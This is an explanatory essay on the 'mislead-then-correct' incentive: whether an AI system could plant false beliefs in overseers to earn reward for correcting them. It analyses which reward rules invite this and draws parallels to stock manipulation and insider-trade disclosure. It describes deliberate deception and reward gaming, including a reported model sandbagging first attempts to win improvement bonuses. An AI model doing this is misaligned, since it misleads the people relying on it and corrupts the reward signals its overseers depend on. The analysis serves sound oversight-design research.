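# Could an AI system mislead its overseers now in order to profit from correcting them later?

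## The strategy and the arithmetic of when it pays

A mislead-then-correct strategy means misleading someone in order to earn a reward later for correcting them. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *AI mistake seeding* describes a cousin who did this at school. Pupils had to draft, proofread and correct their essays on a fixed schedule. The cousin's first draft contained too few errors, so he got a bad grade at the next step. On later essays he added typos and grammar mistakes on purpose and could get an A overall.

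Something similar could happen with AI systems. Developers train many of them by reinforcement learning, in which the system acts, a judge scores the act, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If fixing a wrong answer or correcting someone's mistaken belief raises the score, a system could score higher by causing the mistake first. The post raises this possibility for chatbots, which might learn to make easy errors in one message so that they can fix them in the next. Everything may look fine by the end of the exchange, but until the correction, the person relying on the system holds a false belief and may act on it. The repeated corrections also make the system look more useful than it is.

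### What counts as planting

The overseer is the person, institution or model whose judgement decides an AI system's reward. A number from 0 to 1 can represent the overseer's belief in a claim, where 0 means certain it is false, 1 means certain it is true, and 0.5 means leaning neither way. Some training schemes already turn such numbers into rewards. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes AI debaters that argue for opposite answers. If the judge ends up 75% confident in one answer, the debater defending it gets a small positive reward and its opponent gets a small negative one.

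The strategy requires both planting and correction. Planting means deliberately moving the overseer's belief away from the truth, through a false statement, a bad answer or selective evidence. Correction means that the same agent later moves the belief back towards the truth and earns a reward for it.

An honest mistake that the agent later fixes can move the overseer's belief along the same path, and earn the same reward, as a deliberate one. The difference is why the agent made the mistake. *Tall tales at different scales*, a post on measuring deception in language models, defines lying as a contradiction between what a model says and what it believes. This excludes honest errors, but it also excludes planting a false belief through selective evidence, where every statement is true. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception in AI models, has a definition that fits better.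 It defines strategic deception as "attempting to systematically cause a false belief in another entity" to bring about some outcome. Training can make even this distinction unclear, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever came before the reward. A reward rule that gives too much reward for repaired accidents could therefore make accidents more frequent before the system has anything like a plan.

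Ordinary lying depends on the truth staying hidden. A seller who hides the damp in a house profits for as long as the buyer believes the walls are dry. An agent using the mislead-then-correct strategy needs to be the one who reveals the truth, so an overseer who inspects only the final belief will find nothing wrong. In sandbagging, AI researchers' term for hiding ability, the false belief is about the system's own skill, and the system may gain most by never correcting it. The pupil with the typos did write below his ability, but only so that he could show an improvement at the next step.

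### One belief, four ways of paying

Suppose a claim is true and the overseer assigns it a probability of 0.5. The agent has evidence that would raise this to 0.9. It can present that evidence immediately, or it can first lower the probability to 0.2 with misleading evidence and then raise it to 0.9. In this example, the overseer trusts the agent and continues to trust it just as much after the correction.

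| What the reward pays for | Straight to 0.9 | Down to 0.2, then up to 0.9 | Gain from planting |
|---|---|---|---|
| All movement | 0.4 | 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Improvements only | 0.4 | 0 + 0.7 = 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Net movement towards the truth | 0.4 | −0.3 + 0.7 = 0.4 | 0 |
| Final accuracy | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

An overseer can pay for all movement without knowing the truth, because they only need to know whether their own mind has changed. Katja Grace's *How to buy a truth from a liar* proposes a version of this rule for hiring an untrusted expert who has plenty of evidence. The buyer pays each time they change their mind on a yes-or-no question within a set period. An expert who wants the most money will keep presenting evidence as long as some of what remains would change the buyer's mind again, so the buyer should finish with the right conclusion, though they will also have paid for each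 change to the wrong one.

The pupil's school came closer to rewarding only improvement. That rule is appealing because it doesn't penalize early mistakes, but it lets an agent gain by making them deliberately. The gain from planting an error equals the drop it causes in the overseer's belief, here 0.3, provided the belief ends at the same level with or without the error. The rule also doesn't limit the agent to one drop. The agent can push the overseer's belief from 0.9 back to 0.2 and collect another 0.7 on the way up, and it can keep doing this for as long as the overseer keeps following. *MM-ReCoder* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a trained model exploited this kind of opening by writing very poor first attempts once training gave a bonus for improving on them.

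Planting under this rule does not require a false statement. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) set a team of AI agents to find the option with the highest total in a table of ratings. Each agent sees only part of the table. An agent earns reward when the ratings it shares raise the probability of the correct option, calculated from what its teammates know. A true rating can temporarily lower that probability, for instance when the best option scores badly on one attribute. The scheme penalises fabricated ratings, but it does not penalise an agent for lowering the probability with a true one. So an agent that holds one poor rating and several good ones for the best option would earn more reward by sharing the poor rating first than by sending everything in one message. Sharing the poor rating separately incurs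 only a small per-statement penalty, and the good ratings then raise the probability from a lower starting point.

Charging for movement away from the truth removes the gain. Call the overseer's successive beliefs in the true claim b₀, b₁, and so on up to bₙ. Net-movement pay then adds up to

(b₁ − b₀) + (b₂ − b₁) + … + (bₙ − bₙ₋₁) = bₙ − b₀.

Every belief between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel and the total payment depends only on the first and last beliefs. This is called a telescoping payment. Scoring rules, which pay forecasters according to their stated probabilities and what then happened, can telescope in the same way when each forecaster receives the change in score.

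Some methods for training language models already have this form. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) describes one called IGPO, in which a model gathers information over several turns and its reward at each turn is the change in the log-probability it gives to the right answer. Taking logarithms changes the sizes of the rewards, but the cancellation still holds. Measured in bits, the detour in the example receives −1.32 and then +2.17, for a total of 0.85, the same as the straight route. If the method rewarded only improvements, the detour would receive 2.17 and the straight route 0.85. That is a much stronger incentive to take the detour than the 0.7 against 0.4 in the table, because logarithms magnify changes that start from a low probability. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of how such training assigns credit, says IGPO's main limitation is that it needs a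 reliable estimate of the probability of success at every turn.

With a telescoping payment, the agent can profit from misleading the overseer only by tampering with the starting belief. If it can lower the overseer's belief to 0.2 before the payments begin, perhaps in an earlier conversation, net-movement pay will give it 0.7 for raising that belief to 0.9. Final-accuracy pay avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the starting belief.

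Even so, rewarding only final accuracy gives an agent the same reward whether it is honest throughout or plants a false belief and corrects it later. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, note that such a reward does not depend on the path a model takes, even if the model abandons a correct answer and then returns to it. The reward therefore gives the agent no reason to plant a false belief or to avoid planting one, and a small side benefit could decide which it does.

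A larger difficulty is that every rule except the one that rewards all movement requires somebody to know the truth. The tasks in the training schemes above come with answers, but oversight is hardest for tasks without an answer key, where "the truth" in the formula becomes whatever the evaluator concludes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a football referee who earns a reward for each call that an infallible video review finds correct after the match. This referee does best by giving an honest opinion. If the evaluator makes mistakes and the agent learns to predict them, dishonesty can earn more reward instead. A telescoping reward would then remove the gain from misleading the evaluator first and correcting the error later, but it would still reward the agent for ending at a wrong answer.

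Researchers who measure deception face the same choice between counting the whole path and counting its two ends. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) simulated conversations, such as a seller persuading a buyer to view a house, and used a separate language model to report the listener's beliefs after each statement. One of their measures, deceptive regret, adds up all the movement in the listener's beliefs, in either direction. Another, belief misalignment, compares the listener's distance from the truth at the end with the distance at the start. Both are divided by the number of statements. On the two-step detour, deceptive regret is 0.5 and belief misalignment is −0.2, where a negative figure means that the listener ended nearer the truth. Belief misalignment agreed best with human ratings of deceptiveness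 (a correlation of 0.79, against 0.74 for deceptive regret), and it is a sensible measure of ordinary lying. However, it would rate an agent as not deceptive if the agent misled its listener and then corrected the false belief.

### Detection, rivals and delayed reward

Four factors decide whether the strategy is profitable: what is rewarded, the expected penalty, who can act between the deception and the correction, and how much later reward counts in favour of the earlier deception. A scheme that rewards only improvements shows the effect of each.

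Let p be the chance that the overseer traces the false belief back to the agent, and L the penalty, in the same units as the reward. Planting adds 0.3 and costs pL on average, so it pays when

0.3 > pL.

With a penalty of 1, the overseer must trace at least 30% of planted errors to remove the profit. If it can only take back the 0.7, it must trace about 43%. Tracing is the hard part because a planted error and an honest one can look identical, and punishing both would teach the agent not to report its honest mistakes.

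The chance p can also change during training. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) examines whether models become honest or merely go undetected when a lie detector flags suspicious answers for more careful review during training. If they merely go undetected, p has fallen and the planting continues. A reward-seeking model, as defined in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), optimises for what it believes the grader rewards. The relevant p and L are therefore the ones it expects, and a penalty it has never learned about does not deter it.

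Someone else can also spoil the plan by correcting the overseer first. Suppose this happens with probability q and takes the belief to 0.9. By planting, the agent gives up a certain 0.4 for a 1 − q chance of 0.7, so it earns less on average than it gave up once q exceeds three sevenths, again about 43%. Under net-movement pay a rival does more damage, because the agent has already lost 0.3 for the drop and the rival collects the 0.7.

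The main objection that *AI mistake seeding* raises to its own worry is that training usually rewards a chatbot only for its latest reply, so a high score for a correction would not reinforce the earlier reply that contained the mistake. The discount factor, γ, is the weight from 0 to 1 that training gives to later rewards when it credits an earlier action. If training rewards only improvements, planting a mistake earns nothing now and 0.7γ in present terms, compared with 0.4 for not planting one, so planting is the better strategy only when γ is above about 0.57. If training rewards all movement, a γ above 0.14 is enough.

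At γ = 0 the agent is myopic, meaning that it considers only each action's immediate reward. Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making*, which proposes rewarding one model for shifting a prediction of what a human will conclude, depends on this kind of myopia. Training methods can partly achieve it through how they assign reward. *CIGPO* (2026) rewards each turn for its own information gain and passes back no discounted reward from later turns. Chen and colleagues likewise assign the reward for a shared rating directly to the words that stated it, which weakens the incentive to release the poor rating first. However, myopia does not make it safe to reward all movement. If a lie would move the overseer from 0.5 to 0.05, that single step gives a reward of 0.45, and a myopic agent will choose it over an honest step that gives 0.4.

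Put together, and assuming that the penalty counts in full and falls whether or not the agent gets to make its correction, planting under improvements-only pay is worthwhile when

0.7γ(1 − q) − pL > 0.4.

Markets are a useful comparison because a price can serve as a running measure of belief. In *From Competition to Coordination* (2025), for example, AI models trade until the price settles at a shared probability. Traders have also long had reasons to push a price the wrong way and then profit when it returns. The comparison is weak where an overseer can change the payment rule, and where a market has no single judge of the truth for the trader to persuade.

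## Trades that push a price and then reverse

A trader can mislead a market without saying anything false. *Stock Price Manipulation* (Allen and Gale, 1992) divides manipulation into action-based, information-based and trade-based types. Action-based manipulation changes a company's actual or apparent value. The encyclopedia entry *Market Manipulation* gives the example of sabotaging a company's factory. Information-based manipulation spreads false reports or rumours. Trade-based manipulation moves a price through buying or selling alone. It is the closest market analogue to planting a false belief through selective evidence, because every trade is real.

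The US Securities Exchange Act of 1934 outlawed releasing false information about a company. It also barred managers from selling their own firm's shares short (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less), which removed one way to profit from harming the firm. Allen and Gale asked whether a trader with no inside knowledge could still make money just by buying and then selling shares.

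It isn't obvious that a trader can profit by pushing a price and then reversing the trade. Buying raises the price the trader pays, and selling lowers the price the trader gets. A trader who makes a round trip, ending with the same holdings they started with, should therefore end up buying high and selling low. Aggarwal and Wu (2006), in *Stock Market Manipulations*, call this the unraveling problem. Daniel Fischel and David Ross argued in 1991 that the law need not ban such trading because it is self-defeating. Fox, Glosten and Rauterberg (2018), in *Stock Market Manipulation and Its Regulation*, explain Fischel and Ross's reasoning: if other traders suspect that a buyer has inside knowledge, they will suspect the same when that person sells, so the price should fall about as far as it rose. The trader also loses the gap between the buying and selling price on every share. Fox, Glosten and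 Rauterberg reply that this assumes prices respond equally strongly to buying and selling, and that sometimes they predictably do not.

### Why other traders follow

In Allen and Gale's model, other investors can't tell whether a large buyer knows that the shares are too cheap, perhaps because a takeover is coming, or only wants to push the price up. Investors who think the buyer might be informed raise their own valuation, but by less than they would if they were sure. A manipulator can then sell to them before the truth comes out.

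Aggarwal and Wu build a simple model on this idea. It has an insider who knows whether a share will be worth a lot or a little, ordinary holders who will sell more shares at higher prices, and "information seekers", who watch the trading and try to work out what the insider knows. Say the share will be worth 150 or 50 with equal probability, so its price starts at 100. An insider with good news always buys, while one with bad news buys half the time, against their own information, and otherwise doesn't trade.

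When the information seekers see a purchase, the chance of good news is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25), or two thirds, so the share is worth about 116.67 on average. Nine information seekers compete to buy it, and the resulting price in the model is 115. The insider, who bought at 107.50, sells to them at 115 and makes 7.50 on a share that will be worth 50.

Following the insider is profitable on average for the information seekers, who pay 115 for something worth 116.67 on average, even though they lose money a third of the time. Having more information seekers increases the manipulator's profit, because they compete for the shares and push up the price. With a single information seeker, the price would reach only about 108.33 and the manipulator would make about 4.17 a share.

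But manipulation works only while enough of the similar-looking trades are honest. If insiders with bad news always bought, other traders would learn nothing from a purchase, so the price would stay at 100 and the manipulation would earn no profit.

The model also works only if honest insiders sell early. An insider with good news could wait and receive 150, but would then no longer behave like the manipulator. Aggarwal and Wu prevent this by assuming that holding shares for a long time is costly for insiders. In the example, that cost must be at least 35 a share, which is a strong assumption. Allen and Gale's own result relies on a different restriction. According to *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage* (Huberman and Stanzl, 2004), it holds because traders can trade only limited amounts.

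### When buying moves the price more than selling

Allen and Gorton (1991), in *Stock Price Manipulation, Market Microstructure and Asymmetric Information*, find that manipulation can be profitable because some sellers need cash right away, while buyers can usually choose when to trade. Earlier models assumed that traders with no special information were equally likely to buy or sell. Uninformed buyers do best to trade at the same times as one another, when they are less likely to be dealing with someone who knows more than they do. At other times, a purchase is more likely than a sale to come from an informed trader, so it moves the price further.

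Suppose buying one share raises the price by 2, selling one lowers it by 1, and every trade takes place at the price after its impact. If the price starts at 100, a trader who buys five shares one at a time pays 102, 104, 106, 108 and 110, or 530 in total. Selling them one at a time brings in 109, 108, 107, 106 and 105, or 535, for a profit of 5. The same strategy loses 1 with two shares, breaks even with three and makes 35 with ten. The asymmetry has to build up over several trades before it covers the cost of buying at prices the trader has pushed up.

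Jarrow (1992), in *Market Manipulation, Bubbles, Corners, and Short Squeezes*, defines a large trader as anyone whose trades change prices. He shows that, under reasonable assumptions about how prices form, such a trader can have a risk-free strategy for making money, and he gives conditions that rule this out. One route to profit is price momentum, where a rise caused by today's purchase tends to raise later prices too. Gastineau and Jarrow (1991), in *Large-Trader Impact and Market Regulation*, describe how a trader can exploit this by creating a trend and then reversing the trades. The information seekers in Aggarwal and Wu's model might help a trend continue, since they buy because somebody else has bought.

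### The shape of price impact

Huberman and Stanzl ask more generally which relations between trade size and price change would leave no profitable round trip. They set aside why trades move prices and assume only that someone has measured how far they move them.

The trader in the model knows nothing special about the asset but can trade any amount, as many times as the strategy needs. Other people's orders and the effect of news are random and average zero. A trade can have a temporary impact, which affects only its own price, and a permanent impact, which carries over to later prices. The relationship between each impact and the size of the trade stays the same over time. A round trip counts as manipulation if its expected profit is positive, even if it sometimes loses money.

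Under these assumptions, permanent impact must be linear, meaning that a trade twice as large must move the price exactly twice as far. The proof gives a profitable round trip for every other case. If purchases move the price more than equally large sales, the trader can repeatedly buy and then repeatedly sell, as in the example above. The gain from the asymmetry grows with the square of the number of trades, while the total cost of their immediate impact grows only in proportion to the number, so a long enough series is profitable. If sales move the price more, the trader can start by selling. If a large trade moves the price less than several small ones adding up to the same amount, the trader can buy in small pieces and sell in one block. If it moves the price more, the trader can buy in blocks and sell in small pieces.

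Buying in small pieces and selling all at once can make money if price impact follows a square-root rule. Suppose again that the price starts at 100 and each trade takes place at the price after its impact, but that a trade of size q now moves the price by √q. Nine purchases of one share each take place at 101, 102 and so on up to 109, and cost 945 in total. Selling all nine shares at once lowers the price by only √9 = 3, to 106, and brings in 954, for a profit of 9. With linear impact, the same sale would lower the price by 9, back to 100, and bring in 900, for a loss of 45.

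The square-root profit comes entirely from trading in different sizes. If the trader sold the nine shares one at a time, the sales would bring in 936 and the round trip would lose 9 under either rule. With linear impact, the price after any series of trades depends only on the net number of shares bought. Moves up and down cancel like the steps in a telescoping payment, so the trader cannot profit by splitting up the trades.

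A linear permanent impact is also enough to prevent manipulation in their model, as long as the immediate impact is the same size for purchases and sales and at least half the permanent impact. The temporary impact can be nonlinear.

The square-root example does not show that traders could make this profit in real markets. In *A fully consistent, minimal model for non-linear market impact*, Donier, Bonart and colleagues (2014) call a square-root law of impact "universally observed" for meta-orders, which are large orders that traders carry out in pieces. Nine purchases in quick succession would be one such order, and might move the price by closer to 3 than to 9. Their model produces the square-root law but allows no price manipulation. The risk of manipulation also depends on how impact fades. In *Price manipulation in models of the order book*, Gatheral (2009) reports that impact must still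 be linear to prevent manipulation if it decays exponentially. If it decays more slowly, following a power law, some nonlinear rules can avoid manipulation as long as the exponents of impact and decay satisfy certain inequalities. Huberman and Stanzl suggest that published estimates of nonlinear impact may have mixed up temporary and permanent effects, or missed changes over time.

A round trip can be profitable even when price impact is linear at every moment, if that impact changes over time. In one of Huberman and Stanzl's examples, the price starts at 10, each share bought in the first two periods raises it by 1, and trades in the third period do not move it. A trader who buys one share at 11 and another at 12 can sell both at 12 and make 1. Buying when trades barely move the price and selling when they move it a lot loses money.

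Fox and colleagues give a realistic case in which a manipulator trades just before a company announces its earnings. Dealers worry then that anyone placing a large order may have seen the figures, so they adjust their prices sharply. They worry less after the announcement, and the manipulator can reverse the trades with a smaller effect on the price. This is risky because real insiders may also be trading before the announcement, possibly in the opposite direction. Fox and colleagues also describe markets with many stop-loss orders, which execute automatically once the price reaches a set level. A manipulator's purchases can trigger further purchases and drive the price up faster than it will later fall. A third opportunity arises when few people are offering to sell near the current price but many are willing to buy.

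Traders usually have to place small test trades to discover stop-loss orders and thin supply. Fox and his co-authors therefore propose punishing profitable round trips that follow such tests. For trades around an earnings announcement, they see no comparable evidence except something like an email revealing the trader's purpose. A trader who can profit in a linked market needs none of these asymmetries and can afford to lose money on the round trip.

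### What prosecuted cases look like

Aggarwal and Wu collected 142 manipulation cases from the releases of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) between January 1990 and October 2001. In about 85% of them the manipulators tried to raise a price, and in under 1% they tried to lower it. Nearly half the cases involved shares traded outside the main exchanges, in small markets where a modest order could move the price and companies had to disclose little. Only three cases took place on the New York Stock Exchange.

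The people involved were often those other investors would expect to be well informed. Brokers took part in 64% of cases and company insiders in 48%. This fits the idea that a manipulator needs to pass for an informed trader.

Aggarwal and Wu compared prices before, during and after the manipulation for the stocks with usable data (51 to 60, depending on the test). They did not know when the manipulators had switched from buying to selling, so they split each manipulation period in half and treated the first half as buying and the second as selling. The average cumulative return was 221% going into the first half and another 174% from the first half to the second. Prices then fell by 27% on average. Aggarwal and Wu take this as evidence that manipulators sold for more than they paid, and that the unraveling problem does not apply in practice. They also say it contradicts Allen and Gorton's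 model, in which the price falls as the manipulator sells. These conclusions depend on the assumption that selling began halfway through.

Stocks with more trading rose further over the whole manipulation period, as the model predicts if trading volume indicates how many information seekers are present. But a rising price also attracts trading, so the number of information seekers may not have driven the returns. Contrary to the model, prices in the year after the manipulation were still higher than before it began.

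A bigger problem is that few of these cases were purely trade-based. Manipulators bought and then sold in 55% of them, but 56% of cases involved rumours and 40% involved wash trades (trades between accounts that the same people control) or accounts held in other people's names. The share price of WAMEX Holdings, which claimed to be planning an electronic stock-trading system, rose from $1.375 to $22 in about six months. According to the SEC, the people behind the scheme pushed the price up with prearranged trades, but also announced funding that the company had never received. They made over $24 million, though it is hard to say how much of that they could have made without the lies.

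Aggarwal and Wu give a cleaner example in a footnote. On 2 August 2004, the bank Citigroup placed orders to sell €11 billion of European government bonds within two minutes. The trading platform required dealers to keep quoting prices within narrow limits, so prices could not fall as fast as they otherwise would have. Citigroup later bought back €4 billion of bonds before many dealers stopped trading, and made €15 million because the rule kept the market from reacting in time.

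Prosecuted cases cannot show how common this kind of manipulation is, because they leave out manipulators who were never caught and attempts that failed unnoticed. *Market Manipulation: A Comprehensive Study of Stock Pools* (Jiang and colleagues, 2005) examined the 1920s trading syndicates that prompted the American rules. It found unusually heavy trading, but only modest average price rises in the short run and no abnormal performance in the long run. Putniņš's survey *Market manipulation* (2011) concludes that manipulation happens in many kinds of market and that researchers know little about how often. The evidence shows that round trips can be profitable, but not that they usually are.

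### Moving trust instead of a price

When an AI system tries to influence its overseer, the overseer's trust in the system can correspond to the price. A trade is then a message, such as an answer or a correction, and price impact is how far the message moves that trust. A round trip is an error followed by a full correction, which leaves the overseer knowing no more about the subject than if the system had given the right answer at once.

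An agent's incentive to make and then correct an error depends on whether trust also returns to the level it would have had without the error. In each profitable round trip worked through above with fixed impact rules, the price finished higher than it started, even though the trader held no more shares than before. Similarly, an overseer's trust could rise more after a correction than it fell because of the error. If an error lowers trust by 2 points and correcting it raises trust by 3, an agent that makes and corrects ten errors ends up 10 points above one that makes none. A trader needs several trades to recover the cost of buying at rising prices, but an agent rewarded for its final level of trust can gain from the first error it corrects.

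An overseer could easily react this way, because everyone makes mistakes and someone who owns up to one seems unusually honest. That judgement may even be sound as long as most corrections follow real accidents, just as the information seekers were right to follow a buyer who was usually honest. If planted errors became common, a correction would no longer be good evidence of honesty. Information seekers who follow a manipulator eventually see the share price fall to 50, but an overseer who sees an error corrected may never find out that it was deliberate.

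Size and timing can create the same opportunity. An overseer might treat an answer with nine mistakes as one bad answer and take off 3 points, then award a point for each of nine separate corrections. Or they might skim routine answers but read closely during a review, so that an error in a routine answer loses few points and correcting it during the review gains many. A human trader has to look for such weaknesses with test trades, but reinforcement learning could find them by chance because training tries out many behaviours.

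An overseer can remove these opportunities by making sure that a correction restores exactly as much trust as the error removed, however the agent divides up its messages and whenever it sends them. The drawback is that an agent gains nothing by pointing out an honest mistake the overseer has not noticed, because the loss and recovery of trust happen together and cancel out.

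## Insiders who must disclose their trades

Directors and senior managers of US companies have to report trades in their own company's shares within two business days. Until 2002, the deadline was ten days after the end of the month in which they traded, according to Gelsomini's *Public Disclosure by 'Small' Traders*, so a report could appear almost six weeks after the trade. The reports help other investors learn from the people who know the company best. But an insider who can trade again after a report appears can also use the report to mislead the market.

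### Selling on good news

John and Narayanan (1997), in *Market Manipulation and the Role of Insider Trading Regulations*, showed that an insider with good news may start by selling. Other investors read the report of the sale as a sign of bad news, the price falls, and the insider buys at the lower price.

This costs the insider money, because they sell a share for less than it is worth and give up the profit from buying one. A simplified example shows when it can still be profitable overall. The insider can trade one share before the report and one after it, and only the report moves the price. The share will be worth 150 or 50.

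If the two values are equally likely, the price starts at 100. An insider with good news makes 50 by buying a share and loses 50 by selling one, so selling first leaves the insider 100 worse off than buying. At best, the false signal lowers the price of the second share from 150 to 50, which recovers that 100 but gives the insider no net gain.

Now suppose good news has an 80% chance, so the price starts at 130. For an insider with good news, selling the first share instead of buying it costs only 40, but the report can still change the second price by up to 100. If investors believed every report, an honest insider would make 20 on the first share and nothing on the second. An insider who sold first would lose 20, then buy at 50 and make 100, for a total profit of 80.

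Investors who expect this will trust reported sales less. In the example's equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing strategy alone, insiders with good news sell first 37.5% of the time and those with bad news always do. After a reported sale, there is still a 60% chance of good news, so the price falls only to 110. An insider with good news then makes 20 whether or not they sell first.

An insider with good news makes more money by selling first if the price after a reported purchase exceeds the price after a reported sale by more than twice the profit on an honest first trade. According to Gelsomini, the corresponding condition in John and Narayanan's model is that the value is more likely to fall on one side of its average than the other. Their model also sets the same limit on the insider's trade size in each round. Without a limit, the insider in the example could buy as many shares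 as possible at 130 before anyone read a report.

Only the insider with the expected news has a reason to mislead. Bad news has a 20% chance in the example, so an insider who has it makes 80 on an honest first sale and would give up too much by buying first. An AI system has a similar reason to mislead when its overseer already leans towards the right answer. If the overseer rewards only improvements, raising their belief from 0.8 to 0.9 earns 0.1, while lowering it to 0.2 and then raising it to 0.9 earns 0.7.

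Fishman and Hagerty (1995) found in *The Mandatory Disclosure of Trades and Market Liquidity* that requiring insiders to report their trades can even raise the profits of those who know nothing about the share's value.

### Adding noise to the first trade

*Public Disclosure and Dissimulation of Insider Trades* (Huddart, Hughes and Levine, 2001) studies an insider who can trade any amount. In the two-period version, the insider knows what the share is worth, trades, reports the trade and then trades again. Other people buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the share's value. A market maker, the dealer who sets the price, sees only everyone's combined orders until the report arrives.

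Suppose the insider followed a fixed rule, such as buying one share for every $4 by which the price was too low. The report would then reveal exactly what the share was worth, so the market maker would stop changing the price in response to orders. An insider who secretly broke the rule in the first round could then leave the price slightly wrong and trade an enormous amount at that price in the second. This is why no predictable strategy can be an equilibrium in Huddart and colleagues' model, according to Brunnermeier's *Information Leakage and Market Efficiency*.

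The insider therefore adds a random amount to the first trade. This makes sense only if every possible first trade leads to the same total profit on average. If one trade were better than the rest, the insider would always choose it, and the report would again reveal everything.

Yan, Yang and colleagues, in *Kyle Meets Friedman*, solve a more general model that includes this one. In the two-period solution, each share ordered moves the price by the same amount, λ, in both rounds. Once the report shows how many shares the insider bought, the market maker sets the price 2λ above its starting level for each of them. Let v be the amount by which the share is initially underpriced and x the insider's first purchase, with a negative x meaning a sale. The first trade earns (v − λx)x. The report leaves the share underpriced by v − 2λx, and the best second trade earns the square of that gap divided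 by 4λ. The total is

(v − λx)x + (v − 2λx)²/4λ = v²/4λ.

The first trade, x, no longer appears. The table shows this for a share that starts at a price of 100 but is worth 112, with λ equal to 1. It ignores the effect of other people's orders, which average zero.

| First trade | Profit | Price after report | Second trade | Profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy 9 at 109 | 27 | 118 | Sell 3 at 115 | 9 | 36 |
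| Buy 6 at 106 | 36 | 112 | None | 0 | 36 |
| Buy 3 at 103 | 27 | 106 | Buy 3 at 109 | 9 | 36 |
| Sell 2 at 98 | −28 | 96 | Buy 8 at 104 | 64 | 36 |

In equilibrium, half the variance in the first trade comes from the insider's information and half from the added noise, so the insider's first trade is in the wrong direction a quarter of the time. Huddart and colleagues call this dissimulation and distinguish it from manipulation. The noise hides some of the insider's information for use in later trades, and a trade in the wrong direction earns no more than any other.

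That balance depends on how strongly the market reacts to the report. If the report moved the price by $3 a share instead of $2, selling two shares first would earn 53 in total and buying two first would earn 29. If it moved the price by only $1, selling first would earn 21 and buying first would earn 45. An AI system could therefore profit from misleading an overseer who overreacts to its reports, even if it loses something by making the misleading reports.

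### What the market still learns

Despite the added noise, Huddart and colleagues find that disclosure makes prices reflect the insider's information sooner and lowers the insider's profit. In the two-period case, the first report removes half the uncertainty about the share's value, compared with about 31% after the first round of trading without disclosure. The insider's expected profit is about a fifth lower with disclosure. In *Mandatory Disclosure in Oligopolistic Market Making*, Kim and Choi (2026) find that disclosure halves both the insider's profit and the price impact of each order when there are many rounds and market makers compete fully.

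Kim and Choi also looked at what happened when the US shortened its reporting deadline in August 2002. Across 4,046 stocks, they found that the change narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices more for stocks with fewer market makers. This fits their model, in which disclosure helps most where competition is weak. But the average gap was 2.50% both before and after the change, so the result is better evidence of which stocks benefited more than of whether trading became cheaper overall.

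Disclosure doesn't speed up learning in every model. *Impact of heterogenous prior beliefs and disclosed insider trades* (2011) describes a 2004 model by Zhang in which the insider dislikes risk and the information comes out slowly. According to *Market Fragmentation, Dissimulation, and the Disclosure of Insider Trades*, disclosure can make prices less informative when shares trade in several separate markets that are already transparent enough before trades take place.

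The insider's reason to add noise also depends on how much they expect to learn later. Yan and colleagues compare private information to income that a person can save but cannot borrow. If 70% of the insider's information arrives before the first trade and 30% before the second, the insider adds noise to save some of the first batch, but adds none if the proportions are reversed. An AI system that expects plenty of new findings to report later would have less reason to hold something back now. The incentive would be stronger near the end of a project, when the system has little left to discover but can still earn rewards for its reports.

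### Trading on a leak before an announcement

Brunnermeier studies a trader who receives an imprecise tip about an upcoming public announcement. Other traders know different things about the company's long-term prospects. Nobody has to report their trades, but after the announcement everyone can look back at the price and try to work out what the others knew.

Suppose the tip suggests that the announcement will add $10 to the share's value, and the trader buys. The announcement turns out to be worth only $6. Other investors see that the price had already risen, but they can't tell how much of the rise came from the trader's overoptimistic tip. They attribute some of it to good long-term news and value the share too highly. The trader knows they have overvalued it and can profit by selling.

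A very favourable tip is more likely to be too optimistic than too pessimistic, so the trader already expects, when buying, to sell part of the purchase later. In Brunnermeier's simulations, the trader expects to reverse more than a quarter of the original trade when the error in the tip has ten times the variance of the announcement. The trader also has a reason to buy slightly more at first, because a larger purchase makes the earlier price harder for others to interpret.

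This is a much weaker form of the mislead-then-correct strategy than selling on good news. The trader buys on good news and sells on bad news, makes most of the profit before the announcement, and trades only slightly more than a myopic trader would. The trader would also prefer a more accurate tip and has no reason to add random noise, because other informed traders still trade after the announcement and the price still responds to orders.

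The leak makes the price more accurate before the announcement and less accurate afterwards. The trader benefits because only they know how far their trade moved the price. Publishing the trade alongside the announcement would let everyone else correct for its effect. If several AI systems contribute to an overseer's conclusion, a record of each one's contribution would serve the same purpose. Without that record, a system might have private information that part of the conclusion rests on its own early mistake, and could collect a reward for fixing it.

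### What an insider can do after the report

An insider gains from a misleading report only by trading after others have read it. One answer is to delay the report until the insider has finished trading. In the example where good news has an 80% chance, an insider with good news would then have no reason to sell first, and would buy both shares at 130 and make 40. Gelsomini argues that very tight deadlines cause insiders to add noise, and that longer ones would let them trade openly on their information, up to their limit, before reporting. The median reporting delay is 5 days in Italy, 7 in Belgium and 14 in France.

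The drawback is that the market learns later and, in Huddart and colleagues' two-period case, the insider earns more. For an AI system, one evaluator could check each report for danger immediately, while a separate evaluator, who decides the rewards, would read the reports only after the work was finished. That would preserve early warnings, provided the first evaluator's reactions did not affect the rewards.

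Gelsomini also considers making traders announce their orders beforehand. If the price fell to 110 before the insider in the example sold, the insider would sell and buy back at the same price and gain nothing. Paying an AI system for net movement has a similar effect, because the system loses from the fall that its own message causes.

The main US answer is the short-swing profit rule, *15 U.S.C. § 78p*. It lets a company recover any profit that its directors, officers or large shareholders make by buying and selling its shares, in either order, within less than six months. The rule applies "irrespective of any intention", so nobody has to prove that the insider meant to mislead. In *Adler v. Klawans*, a US appeals court held that insiders may not offset losses against these profits, so a company can recover more than the insider earned overall.

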